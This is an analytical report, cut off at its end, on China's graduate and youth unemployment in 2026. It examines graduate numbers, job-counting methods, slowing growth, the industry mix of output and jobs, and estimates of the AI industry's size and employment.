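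Most of that worsening had already happened by 2025. The average for January to October rose by 0.85 points from 2024 to 2025 and by 0.17 points from 2025 to 2026. If the rapid spread of AI in 2026 was a major new cause of youth unemployment, its effect either barely showed up in the official rate or was offset by improvements elsewhere.

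## Graduate numbers and the jobs graduates seek

China had 12.7 million graduates in 2026, about fifteen times as many as in 1999. It had 850,000 graduates in 1999, the year the government decided to expand university places, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s army of young graduates should be considered assets, not liabilities*.

| Year | Graduates |
|---|---|
| 1999 | 0.85 million |
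| 2014 | nearly 7 million |
| 2017 | 7.95 million |
| 2022 | over 10 million |
| 2023 | 11.58 million |
| 2024 | 11.79 million |
| 2025 | 12.22 million |
| 2026 | 12.7 million |

The 2014 figure comes from the Carnegie Endowment (2014) and the 2017 figure from China Daily's *10 benefits in people's livehood expected in 2017* (2017). Asia Business Daily's *China Faces Job Shortage Despite Surge in College Graduates* gives the figures for 2022 to 2024, and Zuo's *China braces for record 12.7 million graduates entering tight job market* gives the last two. Most of the figures are forecasts made before the students graduated. The number of graduates grew by an average of about 15% a year from 1999 to 2014 and about 5% a year from 2014 to 2026.

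Policy explains most of this growth. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, reported that student numbers rose ninefold between 1997 and 2020 and blamed over-expansion for graduates' poor prospects. The main change was in the share of university-age people who study, since births cannot explain growth on that scale. That share now exceeds 60%, according to *中国高等教育人口的发展趋势*, a projection of the university-educated population. WENR's *Still No. 1. But for How Long?* (2023) put China's university-age population at 79.4 million in 2022, or about 16 million people for each year of age from 18 to 22.

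The yearly total includes graduates of three-year vocational colleges and of bachelor's, master's and doctoral courses. Someone who finishes vocational college, then a bachelor's degree and then a master's is counted in three different years. This helps to explain how China can have 12.7 million graduates when there are about 16 million people of each age and little more than 60% of them go to university. Growth in further study also inflates the total.

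### When the number may peak

Graduate numbers will probably keep rising until at least the mid-2030s. Zuo reported that growth was expected to last ten more years. WENR projected that the university-age population would reach 89.9 million in 2034 and then shrink rapidly. The later decline is mainly due to a sharp fall in births. The education scholars He Zubin and Duan Wenxing, cited in Times Higher Education, noted that half as many babies were born in 2022 as in 2016. Children born in 2016 turn 18 in 2034 and those born in 2022 turn 18 in 2040, so the pool of school-leavers should halve between those years.

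*面向2035*, a study of the resources that universities will need, projects that total enrolment will peak around 2035. Since students take three or four years to finish a first course, the number of graduates would peak a little later, probably in the second half of the 2030s. 贺 and 郭 (2024) project a similar date in *少子化趋势下2024-2050年高等教育生源供需预测与危机预警*. They expect candidates to outnumber university places until 2037, though by a shrinking margin, and there to be fewer candidates than places from 2038.

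The size of the peak is harder to predict because it depends on how far the enrolment rate rises. *2025—2035年我国高等教育规模与经费需求预测* (郭 and 刘, 2023) assumes an increase from 63.4% in 2025 to 77.4% in 2035, which would take the number of students from 48.9 million to 69 million. If the graduating class grew in proportion, it would exceed 17 million. The government could hold the number down by limiting places. However, according to a 2026 newsletter from the Capital University of Economics and Business, the government's education plan for 2026 to 2030 provides for at least 100,000 more undergraduate places at elite universities, equivalent to less than 1% of the 2026 class.

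The pressure will also last longer in some provinces than in others. According to Global Neighbours, the college-age population of Guangdong, a southern manufacturing province, should grow from 5.36 million in 2025 to 6.9 million in 2038, while that of neighbouring Guangxi should decline gently.

### The urban jobs target

The government aims to create more than 12 million new urban jobs in 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's job market generally stable in first 8 months* (2026). The official count had reached 10.52 million by the end of September, or 87.7% of the target, according to human resources ministry data reported in *1至9月全国城镇新增就业1052万人* (果, 2026). The 2026 graduating class is larger than the jobs target, whereas in 2017 there were 7.95 million graduates and a target of over 11 million jobs.

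The gap of some 700,000 between the number of graduates and the number of new urban jobs is not a meaningful estimate of how many graduates will go without a job, because of how officials count new urban jobs. The city government of Xinyang in Henan province, 信阳市人民政府 (2021), defines the figure as the number of people newly in work during the period minus natural attrition, mainly retirements and deaths. Zhang Xi explains that local governments report the numbers to higher levels of government and that people newly in work include unemployed people who find another job. Layoffs are not subtracted.

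Suppose that restaurants in a town lay off 50 waiters in spring and hire 50 unemployed people in autumn. In the same year, 20 graduates replace 20 office workers who retire. The count of new urban jobs includes all 70 hires and subtracts the 20 retirements but not the 50 layoffs, so the town reports 50 new jobs although total employment is unchanged. The retirements offset the graduates' 20 jobs in the count.

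An old table from Fujian province's statistics bureau shows that the count of people newly in urban work can differ widely from the change in employment. In 2000, Fujian recorded 429,000 people newly in urban work, while the number employed in urban enterprises and private businesses fell by about 9,000. In 2006, it recorded 1.33 million, while the net gain was about 541,000. The counts of people newly in work are gross figures, before any deduction for retirements.

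In the same table, rural workers made up half of those newly in work in Fujian in 2006, and graduates of colleges and technical schools only 9%. The graduate share must be much higher now, but migrants and older jobseekers still take many of the jobs. The government's plan for 2026 to 2030 aims to help 25 million unemployed urban workers back into work, Xinhua reported. That is 5 million a year, about two-fifths of the yearly jobs target.

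The government also used to set five-year targets. The target for 2021 to 2025 was 55 million new urban jobs, and the total had reached 59.21 million by August 2025, according to Newsgd's *China's creation of urban jobs since 2021 exceeds target* (2025). For 2026 to 2030 the government kept the yearly target but dropped the five-year one for the first time in decades. *China at risk of increased youth joblessness as labour distress spreads* linked dropping it to uncertainty about AI and employment.

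### Degrees and vacancies

Students choose a subject three or four years before they look for work, and universities take time to change what they teach. ShanghaiTech University (上海科技大学) compared degree courses with about 40 million online job advertisements from January to April 2026 and concluded that universities lag behind the job market. The advertisements cover office work and large cities better than manual work and small towns, so they are a better guide to the jobs graduates want than to all the jobs available.

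Teaching has too many applicants. *面向2035的师范生供需趋势预测*, a simulation of the supply of and demand for trainee teachers up to 2035, found that private tutoring firms absorbed some of the surplus for a time. The government then restricted tutoring under its "double reduction" policy, which aimed to cut homework and after-school classes. In the simulation, there are fewer children to teach, and the surplus gets much worse even if the number of trainees falls as fast as demand. The imbalance stays limited only if the intake is halved first and then cut in line with demand.

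Engineering graduates have better prospects. Engineering accounted for 43 of the 50 best-paid degree subjects in a June 2026 report from the recruitment site Zhaopin, according to GMT8 Press' *Zhaopin* (2026). Recruitment of AI and data engineers grew by about 30%. Zhaopin also found that advertisements for work on AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, rose by 455% in the three weeks after the Spring Festival, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI agent talent demand surges, lifting graduate R&D pay* (2026). Such a steep rise suggests there were few of these jobs a year earlier.

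Some vacancies can stay open while graduates look for work because they require technical skills that graduates lack. Li Chang'an, an economist at the University of International Business and Economics, told China Daily (*Pro-hiring policies yield jobs*, 2026) that AI was increasing demand for highly skilled workers faster than education and training could respond. Cai Fang, a leading Chinese labour economist, had argued more broadly in *The Employment Challenges Facing China* that as growth comes to depend on innovation, there will be surplus workers without the skills for the new jobs.

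Other vacancies are in factory and service work that needs no degree. Government policy suggests officials see shortages of workers for these jobs. The CFR described an effort to raise the status of vocational courses and steer students towards them, and the skills drive in the June 2026 employment plan covers advanced manufacturing and modern services. The size of these shortages is uncertain. Zhang Xi pointed out in 2023 that China had no monthly survey of vacancies, and that its ratio of openings to applicants relied on registrations at employment agencies.

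### Exams and the wait for a first job

Many graduates put off ordinary work to compete for a government post or a place on a master's course. For the national civil service exam in November 2026, 3.45 million people passed the eligibility check for 35,700 posts, or 97 for each post, according to 中国新闻网's *2027年国考平均报录比97：1* (2026). The government offered about 2,400 fewer posts than the year before. Of the 35,700 posts, 24,600 were mainly for new graduates, or about one for every 500 members of a graduating class of 12.7 million.

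The ratio overstates the competition somewhat, because candidates still had to confirm and pay before they could sit the exam. The authorities had also tightened identity checks to stop groups from scaring off rivals by all applying for the same post. Even so, the civil service can hire only a tiny fraction of the people who want to join it.

王 (2026) reported in *2027年全国硕士研究生招生考试报名人数347万* that 3.47 million people registered for the entrance exam for postgraduate courses starting in 2027. This total cannot be added to the civil service exam total, since some people enter both exams. Revising for the civil service exam counts as looking for work in the unemployment figures, but revising for the postgraduate exam does not.

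Further study also postpones the job search. In 2023 TIME interviewed Lu, a 25-year-old translation student who was applying for doctoral scholarships because the job market was "terrible". A second degree may lead to a better job, but it means competing later with larger classes of graduates.

The date of graduation can also affect which jobs graduates may apply for. Peking University's notice to its postgraduates, *关于在校研究生申请2026年11月批次毕(结)业和学位授予的相关工作通知* (2026), explains that some government bodies, public institutions and companies accept applications only from that year's graduates. The date on the certificate determines the year. The university therefore let students due to finish in January 2027 choose to graduate in November 2026 instead, so that they could apply as members of whichever class suited them better.

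### Refused jobs or too few graduate jobs

The 97 candidates for each civil service post show how much many graduates value security. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China's graduate glut* likewise described fierce competition for jobs with stable conditions, social insurance and regular hours. One explanation for this competition is that graduates turn down other jobs they could have, but the conditions they want are modest, and much of the platform work open to young people doesn't offer them.

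Graduates also appear to be becoming less choosy. The MyCOS Research Institute, a Beijing education consultancy, found in its 2026 employment report that the share of graduates going into flexible work, such as freelance and gig jobs, had risen from 4.2% in 2021 to 6.9%, according to Jennings in the South China Morning Post. The increase was slightly larger among graduates of vocational colleges. A smaller share of graduates also put off entering the job market by studying for a further degree.

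The other explanation is that the economy offers too few jobs that need a degree. An academic quoted in Times Higher Education's *Can universities unfreeze China's graduate job market?* said the market "simply cannot absorb" so many graduates, though she also blamed a mismatch between their training and the economy's needs. *中国高等教育人口的发展趋势* projects that the university-educated share of the population aged 18 to 64 will rise from 23% in 2020 to 43% in 2035, an increase of 160 million people. Jobs that need a degree would have to grow at the same pace for all of them to use their education.

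Pay is the best evidence for this second explanation. MyCOS found that graduates' starting salaries were growing more slowly than national average pay, which suggests that employers can find enough applicants without offering more. If graduates were refusing many of the graduate jobs available, employers would have to raise their offers. Slow growth in starting pay is weaker evidence about factory and service vacancies, where employers may leave a job open rather than pay what a graduate would accept.

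The graduating class grew by almost 8% between 2024 and 2026, yet the official August youth unemployment rate barely changed. A larger class therefore does not necessarily raise the rate, even when graduate jobs are scarce. The shortage also varies by subject, and engineers are in demand.

A shortage of graduate jobs is the more convincing explanation, and it also accounts for some of the apparent refusals. When good first jobs are scarce and some employers accept only the current year's graduates, it can make sense to spend a year on exams rather than take the first job on offer. In 2023, Zhang Xi urged the NBS to publish unemployment rates by level of education. These could test the explanation by showing whether graduates are more likely to be unemployed than other young people.

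### Hiring schemes for graduates in 2026

The government introduced several schemes for graduates in 2026. In June, eight central authorities announced a May-to-December campaign for the class of 2026 and for 2024 and 2025 graduates who were still unemployed (Zou, 2026, *Campaign promotes jobs for graduates*). The inclusion of the older classes suggests that officials expected some graduates to be out of work after two years. The Ministry of Education also ran a "100-day sprint" from June to August to help students find jobs around the time they left campus (Zou, 2026, *'Sprint' aims to secure jobs for new workforce entrants*).

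Financial support goes to both graduates and employers. The national list of measures, *全国高校毕业生就业创业支持政策清单* (2026), includes training subsidies and a one-off job-search payment for graduates who are disabled, have student loans or come from poor households. Employers can claim a subsidy for taking on interns who are either graduates still without a job up to two years after leaving university or registered unemployed people aged 16 to 24. It covers living costs, accident insurance and supervision. An employer who offers an intern a contract early may keep the subsidy for the rest of the internship, which removes one reason to delay offering a permanent job.

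In August the human resources ministry, the Ministry of Civil Affairs and the Communist Party's Social Work Department issued a notice on community posts, which are jobs in neighbourhood and village administration and services. *China's youth unemployment rate rises as college graduates seek jobs* (Li, 2026) reports that under the notice all new posts should in principle be open to graduates. The notice gives particular attention to graduates in subjects such as sociology, social work, psychology and law, and it encourages local authorities to create more posts if they have the capacity. Opening existing vacancies to graduates only changes who fills them, so any increase in jobs depends on how many new posts local governments can afford.

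Most of the other schemes help graduates search, train or gain experience. They can fill vacancies faster, but they create few graduate-level jobs. Li Chang'an partly credited pro-employment policies for the fall in youth unemployment in May 2026, but the rate normally falls at that time of year.

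## Slower growth and weaker hiring

China's economy grew by 5.0% year on year in the first quarter of 2026, 4.3% in the second and 4.5% in the third, according to NBS figures in 中国网's *中国发布丨国家统计局：前三季度国内生产总值1071071亿元，同比增长4.6%* (2026). Growth in the second quarter was below the government's full-year target of 4.5% to 5%, and growth in the third matched the bottom of that range. AFP's *China's third-quarter growth narrowly beats forecasts* called the target China's "lowest goal in decades". Growth over the first three quarters was 4.6%, so a little over 4% in the fourth would be enough to reach 4.5% for the year.

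Growth has slowed mildly, to roughly half a percentage point below the average of the previous three years. That alone could hardly explain a youth unemployment rate of 18%. The kind of growth China had in 2026 probably matters more for jobs than the overall slowdown.

### Where the growth came from

| January to September 2026 | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Exports of goods | +16.4% |
| High-tech manufacturing output | +14.3% |
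| Services output | +5.2% |
| Retail sales of services | +5.0% |
| Retail sales of consumer goods | +1.1% |
| Manufacturing investment | −2.1% |
| Infrastructure investment | −4.2% |
| All fixed investment | −7.2% |
| Private investment | −10.4% |
| Property investment | −20.6% |

Exports and high-tech manufacturing did well, while Chinese households bought only slightly more goods and Chinese firms cut investment. Guo Shan of Hutong Research told AFP that exports seemed to be "the only outperformer" (*China's economy grows 4.5 percent, beating expectations*, Hürriyet Daily News). Much of the export boom came from worldwide demand for computers, semiconductors and data centre equipment. The spread of AI abroad was therefore supporting Chinese growth, whatever its effect on office jobs in China.

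The export figure overstates the benefit to the Chinese economy, because imports grew even faster, by 22.3%. The goods trade surplus rose by only about 3.5%, or 0.2 trillion yuan, based on the published growth rates. Some of the extra export income paid for imported energy, which the war in Iran had made more expensive.

Even without property, fixed investment fell by 4.2%, which implies that property accounted for about half of the total decline. Private investment excluding property fell by 6.7%. In August the economist Li Xunlei argued in *“投资于人”应调整增长理念，提高资源配置精准度* (2026) that two of the three traditional engines of growth, investment and consumption, had weakened. Li blamed years of overbuilding in both transport and manufacturing. Building new capacity creates demand at first, but the capacity adds to supply once it opens.

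It is odd for an economy to grow by 4.6% while investment falls by 7.2%, though the two figures are not directly comparable because fixed investment includes spending on land, which gross domestic product (GDP) excludes. Tian, Wright and Feng (2026) also questioned the growth figures in *China’s “New” Strategic Industries Will Not Produce 5% GDP Growth*, a report for the research firm Rhodium Group, writing that China's past economic performance had "clearly been overstated". They found the new high-tech industries too small to replace property and infrastructure as a source of investment. If they are right about past growth, and growth in 2026 is overstated too, weak hiring is less surprising than the official growth rate suggests.

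### Jobs per unit of output

Employment intensity is the number of jobs per unit of output. Services employ about 360 million people, roughly half of all Chinese workers, according to *发展服务业，会拖累经济增长吗* (2026), an article from the Communist Party journal Qiushi. At the pace of the first three quarters, services would produce about 84 trillion yuan in 2026. Their employment intensity is therefore:

360 million workers ÷ 84 trillion yuan = 4.3 workers per million yuan of yearly output

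The figure for the whole economy is about 5, because farming employs many people for little output.

Employment intensity falls as workers become more productive, so an industry can grow quickly while hiring few people. If high-tech manufacturers produce 14.3% more and each worker produces 12% more, they need about 2% more staff.

A factory or building site also supports jobs at its suppliers. Economists estimate these with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others. The basic calculation is:

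total jobs = e (I − A)⁻¹ d

Here d is the demand for finished goods and services, A contains the inputs each industry needs to produce one yuan of output, I is the identity matrix and e contains the jobs per yuan of output in each industry. The inverse matrix adds up every round of purchases. For example, a block of flats needs steel, the steelworks needs coal, and the mine needs machinery. *Comprehensive analysis of carbon emissions, economic growth, and employment* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used a version that also includes households, to count jobs that depend on what workers spend.

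According to 张, input-output models show that high-tech industry generates clearly fewer jobs and less pay per unit of output than property or services, partly because some traditional industries have long supply chains with many small firms. 张 gives no coefficients, but a news item republished by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC attributes to Rhodium a similar finding that the new industries may pay better but employ far fewer people.

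Analysts at the brokerage Southwest Securities calculated in *结构性调整下，细说房地产对经济的影响* (2022) that each extra yuan of property output in the 2020 tables was associated with 1.71 yuan of output across all industries, and each extra yuan of infrastructure output with 2.07 yuan. These figures measure output rather than jobs. They count links with customers as well as suppliers, so they probably exaggerate the effect of building one more block of flats.

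Services can become more important for jobs even as their role in growth declines. In logistics, the contribution to employment rose steadily to 6.23% in 2023, while the contribution to GDP rose and then fell, according to *Compilation of China's Logistics Industry Input-Output Tables*.

#### A worked example

Official figures for the southern city of Guangzhou, published in 广州市统计局's *各行业增加值构成(2020年)*, show what share of each industry's value added (its output minus the goods and services it buys in) goes to workers.

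| Per 100 yuan of value added, 2020 | Workers' pay | Depreciation | Net taxes | Operating surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | 79.5 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| Wholesale and retail | 57.4 | 5.1 | 18.1 | 19.4 |
| All services | 55.8 | 14.7 | 10.6 | 19.0 |
| Industry | 40.0 | 14.9 | 20.8 | 24.4 |

Suppose that value added falls by 100 million yuan in construction and rises by 100 million in industry. The city's GDP is unchanged, but workers lose 79.5 million yuan of pay in construction and gain only 40.0 million in industry. If each worker costs 100,000 yuan a year, construction loses 795 jobs and industry adds 400. If the industrial firms are high-tech and pay 150,000 yuan, they add only 267. Industry would have to grow by 199 million yuan to replace the lost pay.

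The wages in this example are invented. The coefficients describe one city in 2020 and industry as a whole, and they leave out jobs at suppliers. The result still points in the same direction as the input-output models that 张 described.

Government targets give officials little reason to care about this difference. Li Xunlei argues that officials have concentrated on GDP growth because their superiors judged them mainly by it, and on investment because they can control it. He proposes making the employment rate an important measure of their performance.

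#### Graduate jobs and other jobs

A shift from construction to high-tech industry may not hurt graduates, since most building work needs no degree. *投入・産出法による“大卒”就職吸収の業種分析*, an input-output study from the early years of China's university expansion, found that industries differed in how many graduates they could employ, directly or through their suppliers. The total number of jobs per yuan is therefore only a rough guide to graduate hiring.

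In *支撑中国经济高质量增长的动力机制* (2025), Zhang Jie, an economist at Renmin University, argues that growth is weak mainly because high-tech and innovative industries are replacing traditional, labour-intensive ones too slowly. The traditional industries create low-paid jobs, while the newer ones create jobs with middle and high incomes, and better-paid workers would spend more and support further growth. This could work even though high-tech industry employs few people relative to its output, but only if enough people get the better jobs. Engineering graduates can reasonably hope to get one. Graduates in other subjects have much less chance, and young people without degrees who might have worked on building sites have the least.

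### The decline of industries that hired graduates

Property developers, private tutoring companies, internet platforms and banks once offered many graduates their first office job. The evidence of decline since 2021 is strongest for property.

Real estate fell from 6.8% of GDP in 2021 to 5.9% in the first half of 2026, and construction from 7.0% to 5.2%, according to the Beijing News article *房地产“拖累说”，用旧标尺量不出新现实* (2026). Together they lost 2.7 percentage points. Comparing a full year with half a year may distort the fall slightly, but construction was still shrinking, with output down 4.0% in the first half of 2026. If the 1.8 points that construction lost had all gone to industry, Guangzhou's coefficients would imply a loss of pay of about 0.7% of GDP, or roughly a trillion yuan a year. The actual loss was probably smaller, because much of the growth was in services, where pay takes a larger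 share than in industry.

The Beijing News article argues that foreign analysts exaggerate the damage from property. It says that high-tech manufacturing and modern services have largely replaced the lost growth, and that the property business is moving from building homes to trading existing ones. Second-hand homes made up 27% of sales in 2020 and 52% in the first eight months of 2026. This is a fair point about output, but it leaves the effect on jobs unsettled. A second-hand sale may earn an estate agent a commission, but it creates no work for architects, site engineers or developers' marketing staff.

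Private tutoring shrank because the government's 2021 "double reduction" policy barred companies from teaching the main school subjects for profit, not because demand was weak.

The case is much weaker for finance and internet companies. Output in the first three quarters of 2026 grew by 5.8% in finance and by 10.4% in information technology, which includes many internet platforms. These industries may still have hired fewer graduates while increasing output, but 中国网's figures don't cover staffing, so they cannot show whether this happened.

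Workers who lose jobs in declining industries may also find it harder to move to growing ones. Cao Dongbo of Shanghai University of Finance and Economics argues in *在产业协同发展中优化收入分配* (2026) that workers whose jobs disappeared could in the past often learn new skills within the same industry. New industries now require knowledge that is further from what workers in the old ones have. Graduates who chose their degree for an industry that is now shrinking can face the same problem.

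### Why weak demand affects young people first

When sales are weaker than expected, firms usually stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. A firm that dismisses workers has to pay severance and loses people it has already trained, while leaving a vacancy unfilled costs very little. A hiring freeze is also easier to reverse than a round of dismissals, which matters when a firm is unsure how long the weakness will last.

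A small fall in the number of staff a firm needs can cause a large fall in hiring. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 leave each year for other jobs or retirement. In a normal year it wants 3% more staff, so it hires 130 people. If it needs the same number of staff, it hires 100. If it needs 5% fewer, it hires 50 and still dismisses no one. Hiring is then more than 60% lower than in a normal year, although employment has fallen by only 5%. This mostly hurts people looking for work, including new graduates, who have no job to keep.

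Long hours reduce hiring too. The average working week in Chinese firms was 48.3 hours in September 2026, or about six eight-hour days. If firms cut it to 44 hours, they would need about 10% more staff to do the same work. The average was the same in October, so these figures are not evidence that firms were lengthening hours during the autumn to avoid recruiting.

If weak demand is an important cause of youth unemployment, the unemployment rate should have risen most when growth was slowest. The 2026 figures fit this pattern. Compared with the same quarter of 2025, the youth rate was almost unchanged in the first quarter, when the economy grew by 5.0%. It was nearly half a percentage point higher in the second quarter, when growth was 4.3%, and about 0.1 percentage points higher in the third. But three quarters are too few to establish a connection, and sampling error could explain some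 of the differences.

Lu Feng, an economist at Peking University, puts more weight on graduates' choices. In *China's Employment Crossroads*, from the Cheung Kong Graduate School of Business, Lu called it a paradox that there were so many graduates and yet they were "much more selective" about jobs. Selectiveness can lengthen a job search, but it does not explain why private firms cut their investment by a tenth or why graduates' starting pay grew slowly.

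### How the overall unemployment rate stayed near 5.2%

The overall urban unemployment rate can stay low while youth unemployment is high because young people who have left education are a small part of the labour force. If people aged 16 to 24, 25 to 29 and 30 to 59 make up about 7%, 10% and 83% of the labour force, their unemployment rates for August 2026 combine to give an overall rate of:

0.07 × 18.9 + 0.10 × 7.5 + 0.83 × 3.9 = 5.3%

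That matches the official rate for the month, though the shares are estimates chosen to fit it, and the sum leaves out working students and people aged 60 or over. The same shares also account for the 0.1-point rise in the overall rate between July and August. With these shares, a five-point rise in youth unemployment would add only 0.35 points to the overall rate.

A hiring freeze without mass layoffs would produce this combination of high youth unemployment and a steady unemployment rate for older workers, but so would a large graduating class.

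There was little sign in 2026 of a mass return of unemployed migrants to their villages, which would also have held down the urban unemployment rate. At the end of September, 192.7 million rural people were working away from home, 0.4% more than a year earlier. In October the unemployment rate was 4.8% for migrants with rural registration and 5.2% for local residents.

### Industries that were still hiring

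Weak demand did not affect the whole economy. In September, Fu Linghui of the NBS said that tourism and leisure were continuing to expand employment in hotels and catering, in addition to the marked growth in software jobs, 滕 reported. He acknowledged that structural change had reduced employment in some other industries but did not say which. Output figures for the first three quarters support the favourable part of his account. Output grew by 5.5% in hotels and catering, 10.4% in software and other information technology, and 12.3% in leasing and business services.

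Hotels and restaurants employ many young people without degrees, but restaurant takings rose by only 2.4%, so job growth there may be modest. Software is more important for graduates. Its growth is evidence against the claim that graduate hiring had collapsed everywhere, and against the rival explanation that AI was already replacing programmers on a large scale. But Fu did not distinguish between experienced staff and new recruits, and a software company can expand its workforce while hiring fewer graduates.

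Industrial profits rose by 15.7% in the first eight months of 2026, so many manufacturers could afford to recruit, which is another reason for caution about the weak-demand explanation. Their reluctance to invest suggests that they doubted the profits would last, or that they could raise output without more staff. Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026) reported that what the NBS calls new growth drivers accounted for over 40% of growth in the first three quarters. If these drivers employ few people relative to their output, as the input-output models suggest, profits can rise while hiring stays weak.

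The government responded to the slowdown with subsidies for some mortgages and support for infrastructure, which International Monetary Fund officials described as "limited", according to Hürriyet Daily News. Wang Qing, an analyst at the rating agency Golden Credit, expected exports to keep growing by more than 20% until the end of 2026 and investment to fall more slowly. More infrastructure spending would support construction, where wages make up an unusually large share of output, but most of the new jobs would be on building sites rather than in the offices where graduates apply.

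## The size of the AI industry and the jobs it creates

China's core AI industry was officially worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, had over 6,200 firms, and grew by about 40% that year. But it is still a small part of the economy and probably employs only around a million people, so its growth may not create many jobs for graduates in a weak job market.

### Where the figure comes from

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, compiles the figure of more than 1.2 trillion yuan. It was first a forecast, in December 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry to top 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025* (2025). China Daily (2026) reported that in January the ministry was still describing the figure as an expectation. By 5 March the industry minister, Li Lecheng, was presenting it as an actual result, according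 to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026).

CAICT's annual report, *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026), put the industry at over 900 billion yuan in 2024, up 24% on 2023. In August 2026 CAICT estimated that the industry grew 40% in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026). But a rise from 900 billion to 1.2 trillion is only 33%, so either the 2025 total was nearer 1.26 trillion or CAICT has lowered its 2024 estimate to about 860 billion.

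The number of AI firms has also risen quickly. CAICT counted over 5,100 in July 2025, according to China Daily's *China tops global AI development with 1,509 large models* (2025), and over 6,600 in June 2026. 王, 孙 and 杜 (2026) reported in *我国人工智能核心产业规模超1.2万亿元* that officials gave the same 6,600 figure at a Beijing conference in December.

### What counts as the core industry

An official guide to AI standards, *国家人工智能产业综合标准化体系建设指南（2024版）* (2024), divides the industry into four layers. The foundation layer supplies computing power, algorithms and data. The framework layer consists of software tools for building models, the model layer of large models and related products, and the application layer of AI for particular industries. CAICT combines models and frameworks in its estimate:

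| Part of the industry | Share in 2025 | Growth in 2025 | Approximate value | Contribution to growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | 55% | 22% | 660 billion yuan | 35% |
| Foundations | 38% | 59% | 460 billion yuan | 49% |
| Models and frameworks | 7% | 189% | 80 billion yuan | 16% |

The last two columns are calculated from CAICT's percentages and a total of 1.2 trillion yuan. The companies that make China's well-known AI models are in the smallest part of the industry. About half of the growth came from foundations, which include chips and data centres.

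The AI industry's boundary is hardest to draw around applications, where a firm that sells AI can look much like a firm that uses it. Zhu, Geng and He (2026), one of whom works at the NBS's research institute, note in *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* that there is no generally accepted definition of AI. They propose counting every firm in certain industries, such as chip design and robot manufacturing. In other industries, they would search firms' descriptions of their main business for 110 keywords and ask government departments to confirm the matches. The keywords include broad terms such as "cloud computing", "database" and "blockchain", so the count depends heavily on how strictly officials check the matches. CAICT has led the drafting of two industry standards to make such counts more consistent, one defining the AI sector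 and one for identifying AI companies.

Local figures suggest that governments currently define the AI industry differently. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026) puts the city's AI industry at over 550 billion yuan in 2025. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Developed into “Top AI City”* (2025) puts Beijing's at nearly 350 billion yuan in 2024. Even if Beijing's industry had not grown in 2025, the two cities would account for three-quarters of CAICT's national total. That would leave only 300 billion yuan for the rest of the country, including the technology companies of Guangdong and Zhejiang.

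Beijing also claimed half of the national industry, which implies a 2024 total of about 700 billion yuan rather than CAICT's 900 billion. In January 2026, Ding Zhuang, a researcher at Renmin University, put the core industry lower still, at nearly 600 billion yuan, according to Xinhua's *China Seeks to Cushion AI Impact on Jobs, Build Talent Strength* (2026).

### Earlier years and official targets

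| Year | Size of the industry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 22 billion yuan | Older series |
| 2018 | 34 billion yuan | Older series |
| 2019 | 264 billion yuan | Older series |
| 2020 | 303 billion yuan | Older series |
| 2021 | 404 billion yuan | Older series |
| 2023 | about 730 billion yuan | Implied by CAICT's growth rate for 2024 |
| 2024 | over 900 billion yuan | CAICT |
| 2025 | over 1.2 trillion yuan | CAICT |

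The older series comes from a Chinese report on internet development that JILPT (2023) reproduced. It rises nearly eightfold between 2018 and 2019, probably because the compilers changed what they counted. Only the last three rows are reasonably comparable with one another.

The State Council's 2017 AI development plan set targets for the size of the core AI industry of 150 billion yuan by 2020, 400 billion by 2025 and 1 trillion by 2030. According to CAICT's figures, the industry reached three times the 2025 target and passed the 2030 target five years early. This may be partly because the figures use a wider definition of the industry than the planners had in mind.

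### The industry's share of GDP

China's GDP was about 140 trillion yuan in 2025, so the AI industry's 1.2 trillion yuan equals about 0.9% of GDP. The industry's real share is probably smaller, because GDP measures value added and the AI figure appears to measure revenue. Officials announced the figure only as the industry's "scale" or value, but Zhu and colleagues used operating revenue when they tested their method on one region. Tianhe, a district of Guangzhou, also used operating revenue in a report to its local congress.

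Adding up revenue counts the same product more than once. Suppose a chip designer sells chips for 40 million yuan to a server maker. The server maker sells the finished servers for 70 million to a third firm, which builds them into an inspection system and sells it to a car factory for 100 million. The three firms' revenues add up to 210 million yuan, which includes the chips three times. If the chip designer buys nothing in, value added is:

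40 + (70 − 40) + (100 − 70) = 100 million yuan

If the whole industry had the same ratio, its value added would be about 570 billion yuan, or 0.4% of GDP. Imported chips would reduce this figure further.

### How many people work in AI

The announcements of the 1.2 trillion yuan figure do not include a headcount, so employment has to be estimated. AI firms would employ 1.2 million people if they earn 1 million yuan of revenue per worker, or 600,000 if they earn 2 million.

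Under the same assumptions, the industry added roughly 170,000 to 340,000 jobs in 2025, when its revenue rose by about 340 billion yuan, if revenue per worker stayed the same. That is equal to between 1.4% and 2.8% of the 12.2 million people who graduated that year, and experienced workers would have taken some of the jobs. The true number may be lower because half of the growth was in foundations, where companies spend much of the money on equipment.

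Official estimates of the talent shortage are far larger. In an article that the newsletter Geopolitechs published in translation, Gong Piming, a researcher at a think tank under the state planning commission, cited a human resources ministry estimate that China is short of more than five million AI professionals, with a supply-to-demand ratio of 1 to 10. Taken literally, these numbers mean about 560,000 qualified people for 5.6 million jobs. The core industry could not employ nearly that many people, so the estimate must include current or expected demand for AI skills in other industries.

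Recruitment data suggest a milder shortage. The recruitment site Zhaopin had 2.62 openings per applicant for AI engineers in the first half of 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *智联：上半年AI行业招聘企业数同比增24.8% 职位数同比增10.6%* (2026), although the ratio was 8.2 in the car industry. 环球网 reported 3.5 for AI technicians.

Slow pay growth also suggests a milder shortage. Average advertised pay for AI jobs on Maimai, a networking and recruitment platform, rose by only 2.74% in a year, according to 财新网's *脉脉：前7月新经济行业新发AI岗位数量增长790% 平均月薪63160元* (2026). Employers with ten openings for every qualified person would normally have to raise pay much faster. However, a shift towards less specialised jobs may have held the average down.

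### From model research to data labelling

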